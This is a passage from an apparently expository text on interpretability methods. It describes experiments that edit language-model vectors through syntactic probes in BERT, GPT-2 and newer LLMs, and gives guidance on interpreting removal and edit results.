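In the two-dimensional example, Alice scores 1 with France and −1 with Thailand. Reversing these scores requires δ = (−2, 2), which gives Δx = (−2, 0) and moves Alice from (1, 2) to (−1, 2). If the network uses the code, it should now answer that Alice lives in Thailand. Its answer about Bob should not change, nor should its answers to questions unrelated to where Alice lives. A random edit of the same length should have no such effect.

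Feng and Steinhardt ran a test of this kind when they swapped binding vectors, although they estimated the edit from averages instead of a probe. The marriage edits in the study of invented families also targeted one relation, but they changed the network's weights.

### Editing syntax through a probe

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) used syntax probes to edit BERT's vectors. They chose sentences with two possible trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both falling, and "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. They adjusted the vectors by gradient descent until a probe assigned them one of the two trees, then had the rest of BERT predict the missing word.

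Edits made through distance probes had the predicted effect. With a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the plural tree gave plural verbs a higher probability than edits towards the singular tree, at every model layer from 4 to 21. Edits made through depth probes, which read one token at a time, had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, edits made through either kind of probe changed the trees that the probes decoded but had no consistent effect on the model's output.

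Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found that the two halves of BERT's vectors contain largely the same information about word depth. They estimated 2.2 nats in the first half (a nat is about 1.44 bits), 2.6 in the second, and only 2.7 in the whole vector. A probe might therefore read one copy while the later layers use another, and editing the probe's copy would change nothing. This could explain the contrast between distance and depth, which might otherwise suggest that BERT uses a pairwise code and ignores the single-token one.

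Their remedy was to apply dropout to the probe's input during training. With random coordinates missing in every batch, the probe has to spread its weights over all the copies. At a dropout rate of 0.4, edits through depth probes clearly changed BERT's predictions. The question-answering model also responded, which reversed the negative finding of 2021. The later study also used a smaller BERT and trained its probes for longer, but dropout increased the effects within that study too. Giving the question-answering model the correct tree improved its answers to questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?"

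Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another still showed no effect. One was already 99% accurate on the sentences for which the experimenters supplied correct trees, so it had almost no room to improve. Supplying incorrect trees for those sentences would have been more informative.

#### Left-to-right models

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, extended the method to two sizes of GPT-2. They used prefixes such as "Even though the band left the party", in which "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of a later verb. At each step, their probes predicted whether to link two words, and in which direction, or to wait for the next word.

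Three probes embodied different assumptions:

- a geometric probe that compared distances and depths after a linear map
- a small network applied to the two words' vectors
- a network that attended to the whole prefix

Only edits through the two-word network shifted GPT-2's predictions as intended. The largest shift was at layer 2 of the smaller model, where continuations that treat "the party" as a subject became about eight times as likely. Eisape and colleagues also give this change as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20, so one of the figures must be wrong (3 bits would be a factor of eight). They call the effects small in absolute terms and report that the edits also had less interpretable effects on continuations that should not have favoured either reading, so the intervention was not precisely targeted.

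Edits made with a distance or bilinear probe may fail as the geometric probe's did, because a constrained probe can decode a relation even when its gradient points in a direction that the later layers do not respond to.

#### A test on newer models

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, intervened on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They compared questions such as "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The number of steps between "him" or "he" and the following verb is the same in both trees, but structural probes gave a shorter distance for the second question in every model.

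To test what causes the difference, they replaced the vector at "expect" with the vector at "think" from the other question, and vice versa. The words being measured stayed the same. They predicted from a theory of clause structure that putting "think" into the first question would move "him" closer to "eat" and further from "What", and that the reverse swap would do the opposite. All four predicted shifts occurred in 8 of the 13 models. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, this would be expected in about one model. Swapping verbs of the same type produced no consistent shift in either direction.

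The outcome in this experiment is the distance the probe computes, so the result shows that the main verb influences the later words' vectors along directions the probe uses. Chen and Chin describe the structure as causally active among the model's representations, but leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on it.

### Interpreting the result

Each conclusion in the table applies only to the layer, tokens and behaviour in the test.

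| Outcome | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Removal does no more damage than removing random subspaces | No evidence of use |
| Removal does more damage than removing random subspaces | The behaviour depends on something in the subspace, possibly content or position |
| A targeted edit flips one relation and spares the rest, and random edits do not | Good evidence that the network uses the code for this relation |
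| Behaviour is unchanged, and a new probe still finds the relation | The removal was incomplete, so the test is inconclusive |
| Behaviour is unchanged, and new probes of several kinds fail | Evidence against use |

Even the last outcome does not prove that the structure goes unused. Another token may hold a copy, or a later layer may recompute the relation from the words. The model may also rely on other cues. Chen and Chin treat a null result as uninformative because their edited sentences still contained "to" and the original verb forms. A good test therefore uses a behaviour that requires the relation, on examples where the model is often right but not certain.

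An edit can also change the answer when the network doesn't use the code on real inputs. Suppose the code is in coordinate 1, which the later layers ignore. Coordinate 2 is zero in every real vector, but the later layers would respond if it changed. A probe can put equal weight on both coordinates and still decode the code perfectly. Editing a vector along the probe's direction then changes coordinate 2, which alters the answer. A researcher can catch this by checking that the edited vectors stay within the range of real ones along the directions that the edit changes.
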